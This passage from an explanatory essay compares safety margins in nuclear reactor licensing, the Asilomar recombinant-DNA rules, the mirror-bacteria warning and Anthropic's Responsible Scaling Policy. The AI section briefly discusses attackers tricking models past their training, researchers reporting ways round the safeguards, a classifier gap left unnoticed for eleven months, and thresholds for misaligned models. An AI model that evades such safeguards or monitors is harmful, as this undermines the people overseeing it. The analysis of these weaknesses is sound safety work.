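The last row is weaker evidence against the estimate than it appears, because its calculation assumes five independent events and a single wave caused three of them. Counting accidents instead leaves only three events, which fit any true rate from about 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 32,000. The comparison is also rough because the study covered only American designs, while the Chernobyl reactor was a very different type with no comparable containment. On the other hand, including the partial meltdowns at several smaller or experimental reactors would raise the observed rate.

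The record therefore suggests that the study's estimate was too low, perhaps by a factor of three to five. It was still far more accurate than NASA managers' estimate for the Space Shuttle. Today's plants may be less risky than this record suggests, since many have made changes after each accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American campaign group, objects that newer plant risk assessments assume that ageing causes no damage, that reactor vessels cannot fail, and that workers make fewer mistakes than experience shows.

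For new designs, the calculated rates are too low to check against operating experience. The estimate for the AP1000, an American design, is about one core melt in 2 million reactor-years. If such reactors ran for 20,000 reactor-years without a melt, engineers could conclude only that the true rate was probably below about one in 6,700 reactor-years. As with the collider reports, the chance of a flaw in the analysis can also add more risk than the analysis calculates. A 1 in 100 chance that the true rate is one melt in 10,000 reactor-years would add a risk of one in a million per reactor-year, twice the calculated risk.

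### Reactors that need less prediction

Designers can reduce this dependence on calculation with *passive* safety, which uses gravity, natural convection and other physical effects instead of powered pumps. In the AP1000, water flows down from tanks inside the containment, and the steel containment vessel passes heat to the air outside. The design should keep the core cool for three days without grid power, diesel generators or operator action, which removes the shared dependence on electrical power that proved disastrous at Fukushima.

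Small reactors are easier to cool after shutdown because they give off less heat. A large reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat still gives off about 30 megawatts a few hours after shutdown. A microreactor a thousandth of that size gives off about 30 kilowatts, as much as fifteen room heaters, and this heat can escape through the reactor's walls. Some designs also use fuel that slows the chain reaction as it heats up, or seal the fuel in tiny coated particles that hold in radioactive material at very high temperatures.

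The NRC has proposed a licensing route for such reactors, known as Part 57. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026) describes two main entry conditions. The reactor may hold at most 10 tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium, about a tenth of the fuel in a large reactor. The dose at the edge of the site in an accident must also stay within 1 rem, a twenty-fifth of the dose on which planners based the two-mile zone at Three Mile Island. The fuel limit works like inherently safe design, because it restricts how much material could escape without anyone having to predict how. The dose limit depends more on judgment, because applicants may calculate the dose for either a deliberately pessimistic accident or the worst "credible" one, and the second option requires someone to decide what is credible.

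New designs also bring new uncertainties. Natural convection pushes water much more weakly than a pump does, so trapped gas or a partial blockage can slow the flow more. Liquid sodium lets a reactor run at low pressure, which removes the danger of a violent steam release, but sodium burns in air and reacts with water. Molten salts can corrode the metal around them. Designers have few records of how often the new parts fail. Lewis and colleagues endorsed probabilistic assessment only where analysts had adequate data or enough expertise to make credible estimates. A reactor with fewer parts that can fail may be safer than an old one, but less evidence supports its calculated accident rate.

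### The cost of caution

Critics of nuclear regulation argue that excessive margins have caused deaths by keeping coal plants open. Large margins can easily build up without anyone choosing them. If five teams in turn double a figure to be safe, the final requirement is 32 times the best estimate. The President's Commission on Three Mile Island also warned that very complex rules can reduce safety, because people start to treat compliance as the goal.

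An extra safety requirement could cause more deaths than it prevents if it delays a reactor. A common estimate is that coal power kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so if the requirement delays it by one year and coal fills the gap, about 200 people die. If the requirement cuts the annual chance of a meltdown from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, it prevents about 0.0054 meltdowns over 60 years. Each meltdown would have to kill about 37,000 people for the requirement to save as many lives as the delay takes. Three Mile Island probably killed nobody, and a United Nations-backed assessment projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed to radiation from Chernobyl, though some estimates are much higher.

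This is a strong argument against any safeguard that causes a long delay for a small gain. It is weaker against cheap safeguards that cause little delay, such as putting generators on higher ground. The result also depends on what replaces the reactor. If it is gas, which causes roughly 3 deaths per terawatt-hour, the break-even point falls to about 4,400 deaths per meltdown. The calculation also leaves out evacuations, abandoned land and the effect of an accident on other reactors. After Fukushima, Japan shut down its whole nuclear fleet and burned more gas, oil and coal, and Germany sped up its plans to close its own reactors. So a margin that is too thin can also prolong the use of dirtier energy.

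It is also unclear how much of the cost comes from safety rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) cites a think tank's count of only two nuclear plants approved under the framework in use since 1989. But the NRC also licensed several others that utilities never began or finished, which suggests that high construction costs and cheap gas mattered too.

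### The American reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and speed up licensing. The NRC was already developing Part 53, a new framework for advanced reactors, because of a law passed in 2019. It approved the framework on 25 March 2026, and Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) notes that this was more than a year before the legal deadline. According to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026), the rule took effect on 29 April and is optional, so developers can still use the older licensing routes.

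The older rules contain many requirements written for water-cooled reactors. Part 53 instead lets developers of any design show that they meet safety standards, and gives probabilistic risk assessment a central role. Campbell (2026), a lawyer who specialises in nuclear licensing, reports that Part 53 does not repeat the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". In response to comments on the omission, the NRC said that a reference to its general radiation standards was enough.

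On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed a further 553-page package of 17 measures, including changes to siting, emergency planning and quality assurance. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the package would remove "unnecessary conservatism". Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that Nieh expected the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that a separate rule, which the NRC published in November, sets strict deadlines for hearings in which opponents challenge a licence.

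In October the NRC also finalised a rule that lets developers reuse test data and analyses from reactors built under Energy Department and military programmes. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that supporters called the traditional process slow and expensive. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared that the rule would weaken independent civilian oversight, partly because some of the data might be secret. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently, and added wording confirming that safety standards had not changed. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that applicants must identify any differences between the test reactor and the commercial one that could affect safety.

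Reusing good data is sensible, since a working reactor is better evidence than a calculation. But a developer and a regulator who rely on the same analysis may also share its mistakes. The NRC's review is a real second barrier only if the agency has people who can find those mistakes. Bradley Crowell, one of its commissioners, told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced staff, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts. The NRC also narrowed the role of its advisory committee on reactor safety in November, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

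## Recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria

The NRC is loosening its rules after decades of experience with reactors. In the 1970s, biologists loosened comparable rules on recombinant DNA within a few years, with no accidents to learn from. Recombinant DNA research involves splicing genes from one organism into another. Biologists first paused some experiments, then resumed them under strict precautions, and dropped most of the precautions when tests suggested that the danger was small. In 2024, another group of biologists concluded that this approach would not work for mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, and recommended that nobody create them.

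### The pause and the Asilomar conference

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and other scientists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people. Berg could not show that this was impossible, so he postponed the experiment. In 1973 researchers in California published a method for splicing genes into bacteria that was simple enough for many laboratories to copy.

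In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind gave bacteria a drug resistance that their species did not already have. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to each other. The request had no legal force. Its eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the recombinant DNA method and were giving up some of its first uses.

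About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, gave ignorance of the hazards as the reason for caution. Philippe Kourilsky, a participant quoted in *Trust in Science*, said that nobody could find out how dangerous the experiments were without doing some of them. The conference's answer was that most of the work should go ahead behind barriers, with the strictest protection at the start and changes as knowledge improved.

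### Weakened bacteria in sealed rooms

The Asilomar scientists defined four levels of physical containment. The lowest required laboratory coats and banned eating and smoking at the bench. The second banned mouth pipetting, or sucking liquid into a tube by mouth. The third used fans to keep the air pressure below that outside, so that air leaked inwards. The fourth required airlocks, showers on leaving, and treatment of all air and waste. Researchers were to match the level to the estimated risk, though Berg and colleagues admitted that these estimates would be intuitive at first.

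They expected more protection from biological containment, which meant using bacteria and plasmids too weak to spread outside the laboratory. They also wanted researchers to test these organisms rigorously before relying on them. Even so, they wanted some experiments to wait, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning genes for toxins, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that made a harmful product.

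In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the country's biological research, turned these proposals into detailed guidelines. They graded laboratories from P1 to P4 and bacterial hosts from EK1 to EK3. Researchers could partly trade one kind of containment for the other. To clone random pieces of DNA from monkeys or people, for example, they needed either a P4 laboratory with an EK2 host or a P3 laboratory with the weaker EK3 host.

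For an EK2 host, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA under natural conditions. A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so a technician who swallowed a millilitre might take in ten that could maintain the DNA. A litre would contain about 10,000. A weakened host was therefore not enough on its own, and rules on pipetting and culture size still mattered.

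Making such a host was harder than the scientists at Asilomar expected. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, began with *E. coli* that could not make an essential part of its cell wall. Without it the bacteria should have burst, but testing showed that some survived by coating themselves in a sticky sugar, so the first design alone would not have contained them. Curtiss's team also had to stop the bacteria from making the coating, and added other weaknesses, including sensitivity to bile.

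A weakened host resembles inherently safe design in that it protects people even when a technician makes a mistake. But the new strain made the work harder, because it grew slowly and died easily. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to borrow a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research centre, and ended up with rat insulin genes because its samples were contaminated. A rival group in California built the gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines treated less strictly, and got bacteria to make human insulin that year.

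### Testing the danger

The researchers mainly worried that a harmless laboratory bacterium might cause an epidemic. Most used K-12, a strain taken from a patient in 1922 and kept in laboratories ever since. In British experiments published in 1975, volunteers drank K-12, and it generally disappeared from their stools within a week. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in infectious disease reviewed this and other evidence. Researchers had already inserted genes from dysentery bacteria into K-12, and it still did not cause the disease. The specialists concluded that inserted DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic strain, because causing an epidemic takes many traits that work together and K-12 had lost several of them.

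Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at the NIH tested another fear, that bacteria carrying a virus's genes could infect an animal with the virus. They chose polyoma, which infects mice very easily but is not known to harm people. Their team put the virus's DNA into weakened *E. coli*, gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection, and then looked for antibodies that would reveal an infection. The team worked under the strictest containment.

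In results published in 1979, bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA infected none of the mice. Some mice did become infected when the researchers injected DNA containing two copies of the viral genome joined end to end, though the virus itself was far more infectious. Critics objected that gene splicing had therefore created a new, if inefficient, route of infection. They also argued that a single mouse virus was a poor guide to other dangers, such as gut bacteria that produced a hormone. The experiment was good evidence against one specific fear but much weaker evidence about the others.

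An unexpected discovery in 1977 also helped. Animal genes are usually interrupted by stretches of DNA that bacteria cannot edit out, so a random piece of human DNA was unlikely to make a working protein in *E. coli*.

The NIH loosened its guidelines in steps. A revision that took effect in January 1979 lowered the containment required for many experiments and exempted others. From 1980, researchers could do most work with E. coli K-12 in an ordinary laboratory. By the early 1980s most experiments were exempt, but the NIH kept special reviews for the riskiest, such as cloning genes for powerful toxins. In 1982 it rejected a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary.

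Political and commercial pressure also contributed to the change. Members of Congress had proposed stricter laws in 1977, and scientists lobbied hard against them, while companies wanted to start making drugs. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that these pressures led scientists to focus on whether K-12 could cause an epidemic, and to treat the answer to that narrow question as if it settled the whole matter. Her criticism of how the experts presented the evidence in 1977 is fair, but decades of routine gene splicing without a known epidemic have since given much better support for their conclusion about K-12.

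### Why the margin could be adjusted

The Asilomar margin was unusually easy to tighten or relax. In 1974 few laboratories could do the work, and many of their leaders knew one another. Most American laboratories depended on NIH grants, which the agency could withdraw. Companies mostly followed the guidelines voluntarily. Experiments took months, so a delay of a year or two set researchers back relatively little.

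The fears were also specific enough to test. Researchers could ask volunteers to drink K-12 to see whether it would colonise the gut, and could test the effects of viral genes in mice. These tests were safe because researchers could choose mild versions of the danger, such as a virus that did not affect people. If a test had gone badly, the NIH could have kept the rules strict.

The precautions slowed research. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it and considered the dangers imaginary. But in 1974 nobody had shown that K-12 survived so poorly in the gut, and the pause on the most worrying experiments lasted less than a year, which makes it much easier to defend than a permanent ban would have been.

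### What Asilomar left out

People often cite Asilomar as a model of scientists governing themselves, but critics object to that self-governance. The people deciding how much risk to accept had careers that depended on the answer, while laboratory technicians and people living near the laboratories had little say. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), the historian of science Luis Campos calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human". Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and Campos says participants began drafting guidelines only after lawyers brought up liability.

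Others soon demanded a say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend the riskier experiments. A review board of local residents, none of them biologists working in the field, spent months reviewing the evidence and then approved the work with extra safeguards. In 1978 the US government added more members of the public to the committees that oversaw the research. These changes did not stop the rules from being loosened, which suggests that a wider range of people could have taken part from the start without halting the research.

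The organisers had also limited the agenda to accidents. They left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, partly because they thought these subjects would prevent agreement in four days. That made the problem manageable, but weakened *E. coli* offers no protection against someone who chooses to use a dangerous microbe. Soviet scientists attended the conference, and the Soviet Union was already building a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering.

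### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules have a handedness, or *chirality*: they can exist in two mirror-image forms that, like left and right hands, cannot be superimposed. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would reverse both, along with its other chiral molecules. In isolation it should work like an ordinary bacterium, but many of the molecules that other organisms use to detect, digest or infect bacteria would not fit its molecules.

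In 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists at a US workshop chose mirror bacteria as an exciting project for public funding. They hoped to learn how cells work and to make drugs that the body would break down slowly. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended, told Ornes that no immunologist or specialist in infectious disease was in the room. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later became worried about mirror bacteria and took his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford. Relman asked experts in several fields to find a mistake in the reasoning, and none could.

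In December 2024, *Science* published the result, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). The 38 authors included Glass and Kate Adamala, who had earlier received public money to work towards mirror cells. They thought that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away but might, if made, evade much of the immune system in people, animals and plants. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have less to eat, but some nutrients have no handedness and are common enough for many bacteria to grow. The authors could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

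### Why containment may not be enough

Adamala and colleagues found that the approach that worked in the 1970s, making bacteria dependent on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, would be inadequate for the first mirror bacteria. Bacteria can evolve to survive without the nutrient, and people make mistakes. Adding more dependences lowers the chance of escape without removing it, and accidents happen even in high-containment laboratories.

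Suppose one bacterium in 100 million loses a given dependence by chance, and a litre of culture holds a trillion bacteria. If the losses are independent, the expected number of bacteria that have lost every dependence is as follows.

| Separate dependences | Expected escapees in one litre |
|---|---|
| One | 10,000 |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three | 1 in a trillion |

With three dependences, the danger from chance mutations looks negligible, but a person who wanted the bacteria to survive could remove all three. Deliberate misuse is therefore a common-cause failure that the multiplication leaves out. In a 2025 article in Think Global Health, two of the authors call this the difference between a *safe* organism and a *secure* one. They believe that once someone had built the first mirror bacterium, removing the safeguards would take only moderate training in molecular biology. Other laboratories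 could also repeat the method without the safeguards.

Society can also tolerate fewer escaped mirror bacteria than escaped K-12 bacteria. Ten K-12 bacteria in a technician's gut would probably die out within days. If the warning is right, a few mirror bacteria might multiply for years with little to stop them. Adamala and colleagues doubt that antibiotics, engineered viruses or resistant crops could reverse the spread, because nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, likewise treats countermeasures as a limited fallback.

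The authors therefore recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed that these organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They wanted funders not to support such work, and governments to consider controls on a few of the steps leading to it, such as making a complete mirror genome. They did not want new restrictions on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce.

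### The dissenters

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks mirror bacteria would compete badly with ordinary ones. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he compares the proposed limits to banning the transistor because it might lead to cybercrime 30 years later. Other scientists point out that glycans, the sugar chains on cell surfaces, already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, and the immune system can recognise both. A whole mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger immune response than a single mirror protein.

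The evidence on this point is thin. *Adaptive immune responses to mirror antigens* (Stamper, 2026) reports that most studies found weak or absent responses to mirror proteins, but many of the studies are old, and their samples may have been contaminated with ordinary molecules. The findings support part of the warning, but they concern isolated molecules, which stand in for a living bacterium as monkeys stood in for people in the TGN1412 case. The NIH team could put the organism it feared into mice, but nobody can do the same with a mirror bacterium without first making one. Better studies of mirror molecules could still show whether particular defences would work.

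Ting Zhu (2025), a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, supports a ban on creating organisms that could endanger people or the environment, but argues mainly that limits on basic research are premature, and also that they could delay useful drugs. Zhu's group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. Since 2016 it has been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome, the machine that makes a cell's proteins, and in 2025 it was still years from success. A bacterium needs hundreds to thousands of different components, many of them poorly understood.

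Zhu proposes waiting until someone assembles a self-replicating cell from ordinary biological parts. A mirror version would be much harder to make, so governments would still have time to act. That milestone may be closer than it seemed. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that in 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell from non-living components that copied its genome, grew and divided for a few generations. The cell, nicknamed SpudCell, is not alive in the usual sense, and all its parts have the normal handedness. Zhu's plan also needs someone to decide in advance what counts as reaching the milestone.

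Much of the remaining disagreement is about the mirror ribosome. Adamala wants research to stop before anyone builds one, because she thinks the path from there to a self-replicating mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu thinks the gap between the two is large and that a mirror ribosome could greatly speed up the search for new drugs. At a US workshop in September 2025, described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), even Ellington suggested that the ribosome might be a red line.

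Alta Charo, a legal scholar, told the same workshop that a moratorium without criteria for ending it is a veiled prohibition. The scientists who called for the 1974 pause also called for a conference, so the pause had an end in sight. The mirror-life proposal allows for new evidence, but in practice it is close to a permanent ban, because some of the evidence that would be most convincing can come only from the organism itself.

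Governments and funders have moved towards the authors' position. In 2025, UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a global moratorium on creating mirror cells. In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board recommended that countries agree on international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible. The Straits Times reports that in July the United States classed the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which cannot receive federal money, and that scientists met in Singapore in September to work on further recommendations. There is no binding global ban, and many of the restrictions do not cover private funding.

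### The precautionary principle

Both episodes are common examples in arguments about the *precautionary principle*, the idea that people should act against a serious threat before they have proof of it. In its weak form, the principle holds that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing. Governments adopted this form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Few people disagree with the weak form, but it gives little help in deciding how much caution is enough. The strong form prohibits a potentially harmful activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

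The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who applied it to recombinant DNA in 1975 would have had to ban the research, because nobody could show that it was safe. But nobody could show that a ban was safe either, since it could deprive patients of new medicines. Sunstein thinks people miss this contradiction because they look at only some of the risks, usually those of the new technology.

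One reply is to limit the principle to harm that is both catastrophic and irreversible, and Sunstein accepts a version of this. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner draws on John Rawls to narrow it further. He argues that people should choose the option with the least bad worst case when they have no reliable probabilities, would give up little by playing safe, and cannot accept the worst outcome of the alternative. The threat must also be realistic, because otherwise people could block any activity by inventing a disaster.

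Recombinant DNA did not meet these conditions, because a ban would have given up a great deal, including the insulin that bacteria were making for patients by 1982. Mirror bacteria come much closer. The World Health Organization's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying scientific curiosity and technical ambition, and chemists can make mirror molecules without the bacteria. The case for a ban is therefore simpler than the case for halting advanced AI, which could bring very large benefits. Critics such as Ellington can still dispute whether the threat is realistic, but if they are wrong, allowing mirror bacteria would cause a vastly greater loss than an unnecessary ban would.

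The principle is less helpful for the mirror ribosome, because a ban could mean giving up new drugs. A mirror ribosome cannot spread by itself, and its danger depends on how many difficult steps separate it from a living mirror cell. Researchers can study those steps with ribosomes of normal handedness, though each step they master would also make a mirror cell easier to build.

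## Anthropic's scaling policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to aim for a sixfold safety factor between the point where its tests would raise an alarm and the point where a model would become dangerous. It also promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready in time. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. In February 2026 it also dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not, and began publishing long assessments of its models' risks.

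### The 2023 design

Anthropic (2023) loosely modelled its scheme on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, was a set of safeguards, and a model needed the next set once its abilities reached a *capability threshold*. Anthropic placed its models at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. The company defined a catastrophe as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

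The higher AI safety levels were for systems that nobody had built, unlike the highest biosafety levels, which exist for known microbes. Anthropic therefore left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training a model that needed ASL-3.

A model can cross a threshold between tests, because thorough tests take time and companies train models in large steps. To limit this, Anthropic measured progress in *effective compute*, roughly the amount of computing it would have taken to train an equally capable model without any improvements in training methods. If a company doubles the computing and also finds a method that is twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic then set three rules:

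1. Test for dangerous abilities at every fourfold rise in effective compute, and also every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools.
2. Design the tests to trigger early, at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.
3. If a test triggers before the next level's safeguards are ready, pause training.

If a model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock down access to its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Senior staff would then decide whether to delete them. The company could also replace a test that turned out to trigger too early. This exception was reasonable, but it created a risk that Anthropic would relax a test because a model had triggered it, much as managers relaxed the rules for the shuttle's engines after the turbine blades began to crack.

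### How long a sixfold buffer lasts

If a model reaches the early trigger just after a test, its effective compute can grow fourfold before the next one, which leaves a factor of only 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 before it becomes dangerous. The time this leaves depends on the speed of progress. Anthropic's current policy contains an example in which computing and efficiency each improve threefold, so effective compute rises ninefold. If that happens every year, a factor of *f* lasts log *f* ÷ log 9 years. At twice that speed, effective compute grows 9 × 9 = 81-fold a year, and any given factor lasts half as long.

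| Reserve | Time it lasts at ninefold growth a year | Time it lasts at twice the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Full buffer, a factor of 6 | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Worst case, a factor of 1.5 | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

At ninefold growth a year, a model's effective compute grows about 1.7-fold in three months, so the three-monthly tests should detect a threshold crossing with a factor of about 3.5 to spare. The margin shrinks to the worst case of 1.5 only if those tests miss the crossing or if effective compute rises fourfold within three months.

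Even ten months is short compared with the time it takes to build safeguards. Anthropic was already preparing its ASL-3 measures in September 2023 but did not put them into effect until May 2025. But the buffer only had to last long enough for testers to notice the danger and for the company to stop training, because Anthropic had promised not to resume until the safeguards were ready.

The buffer's bigger weakness was that it was measured in effective compute. A model's danger depends on what people can do with it, and a better prompt or a new tool can add to its abilities with almost no extra computing. Anthropic allowed for some of this by applying ASL-3 to any model that could reach the threshold with extra training costing less than 1% of the original training. But nobody had established how the ability to help make a weapon rises with effective compute. If it rises suddenly, a model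 could pass a test comfortably and become dangerous long before its effective compute had grown sixfold. The shuttle's managers had the same problem when they measured their safety margin in inches of rubber, because the joint leaked when cold rubber moved too slowly.

### The admission of October 2024

After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy and included the results in its online log of updates (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests had finished three days late. Some tests had left out basic ways of bringing out a model's abilities, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best, though the company thought it unlikely that they had missed much as a result. In one domain, Anthropic had not explicitly designed its tests to provide the sixfold buffer. It admitted that it could not confidently predict a buffer's size with its techniques, so it had relied on observation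 and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the buffer with a written case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Testers had to assume that attackers might steal the model or trick it into ignoring its training, so they had to test versions without the usual refusals. They also had to forecast, informally, how much further training and better techniques might improve the model before the next round of tests. Anthropic extended the interval between rounds from three months to six because the shorter one had led to rushed work. At ninefold growth a year, a model grows threefold in six months, which would have cut the old factor of 6 to 2.

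Dropping a number that nobody could measure was reasonable, because keeping it would have suggested a protection that might not exist. But engineers usually increase the safety factor when they are unsure of a load. Anthropic had suggested in 2023 that higher levels might call for a larger buffer or a test at every twofold rise, but in 2024 it chose flexibility instead. Testing at every twofold rise would have left a factor of 3 in the worst case.

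The new policy did contain one strong rule, which was that Anthropic would act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. This put the burden of proof on showing safety, as Thiokol's engineers had expected before *Challenger*'s last launch. The rule can work even when nobody knows how far away the danger is, as long as the company recognises that it doesn't know. Its weakness is that the company judges whether its own case is good enough.

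### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic applied this rule in May 2025, before releasing Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the new model did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on tests that stand in for parts of this work. Some outside testers also found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place as a precaution.

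The company could do this quickly because it had started preparing the protections before it knew whether its next model would need them. The protections follow the principle of defence in depth. Separate AI systems check requests and answers as they happen and block a narrow range of dangerous content. Slower systems review conversations afterwards. Outside researchers earn rewards for reporting ways round the safeguards, and staff use the reports to fix the weaknesses. Anthropic also protects the weights with more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave its secure systems, which makes a very large file hard to steal however the thief got in.

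Like lifeboats, these safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent. They use a moderate amount of extra computing and occasionally block a harmless request. Anthropic also said it could remove them if later tests showed that the model was less capable than it feared. Unlike lifeboats, the live checks help only against the kinds of misuse that someone has thought of, and at first they covered only biological weapons.

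Because several layers are themselves language models, a trick that works on one might also work on another. A layer can also fail without anyone noticing, and a count of barriers on paper would still include it. According to a blogger's reading of the company's later risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its classifiers, the systems that check for dangerous content, had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it raised its estimate of the risk for that period.

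### The rewrite of February 2026

By 2026 Anthropic had concluded that fixed thresholds did not work as it had hoped. When it announced the third version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around the thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, because making a weapon also takes practical skill.

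The obvious remedy was to test whether access to a model made people better at real laboratory work. Anthropic supported an extensive trial of this, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The NIH did not have this problem when it tested the dangers of recombinant DNA, because the K-12 bacterium had not changed by the time the results came in.

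Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act together. But it found that its own uncertainty weakened its public case, and the political climate had turned against regulation. The higher safety levels might also have required protections that no company can build alone. Anthropic cited, for example, a RAND report that found that security able to stop the most capable state attackers was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

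Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect in July 2026 and sets out four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for new types. The third concerns people relying, in high-stakes settings, on *misaligned* models, which have aims their developers did not intend. The fourth concerns models that automate research, especially AI research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks every leading developer should do.

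Anthropic now recommends that AI developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not cause a catastrophe of the kind in question, rather than follow a fixed list of safeguards. It expects to meet this standard for known weapons and for misaligned models, but says it cannot guarantee this. Every three to six months, it publishes a *risk report* that covers the possible threats, the evidence, the safeguards, the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify that risk. In a separate roadmap, the company sets public, nonbinding goals and grades its own progress toward them.

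### The argument from competition

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause mainly because of a collective-action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

Whether a pause by one AI developer reduces total risk depends on how much it raises the risk from the others. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, for a total risk of about 4.9%. If one pauses and the others' risk stays the same, the total falls to about 3.9%. But if customers and researchers move to the other four and raise each one's risk to 1.3%, the total rises to about 5.1%. In this example, the pause reduces total risk only if each rival's risk stays below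 about 1.25%. Anthropic has not published an estimate of how much a pause would raise its rivals' risk.

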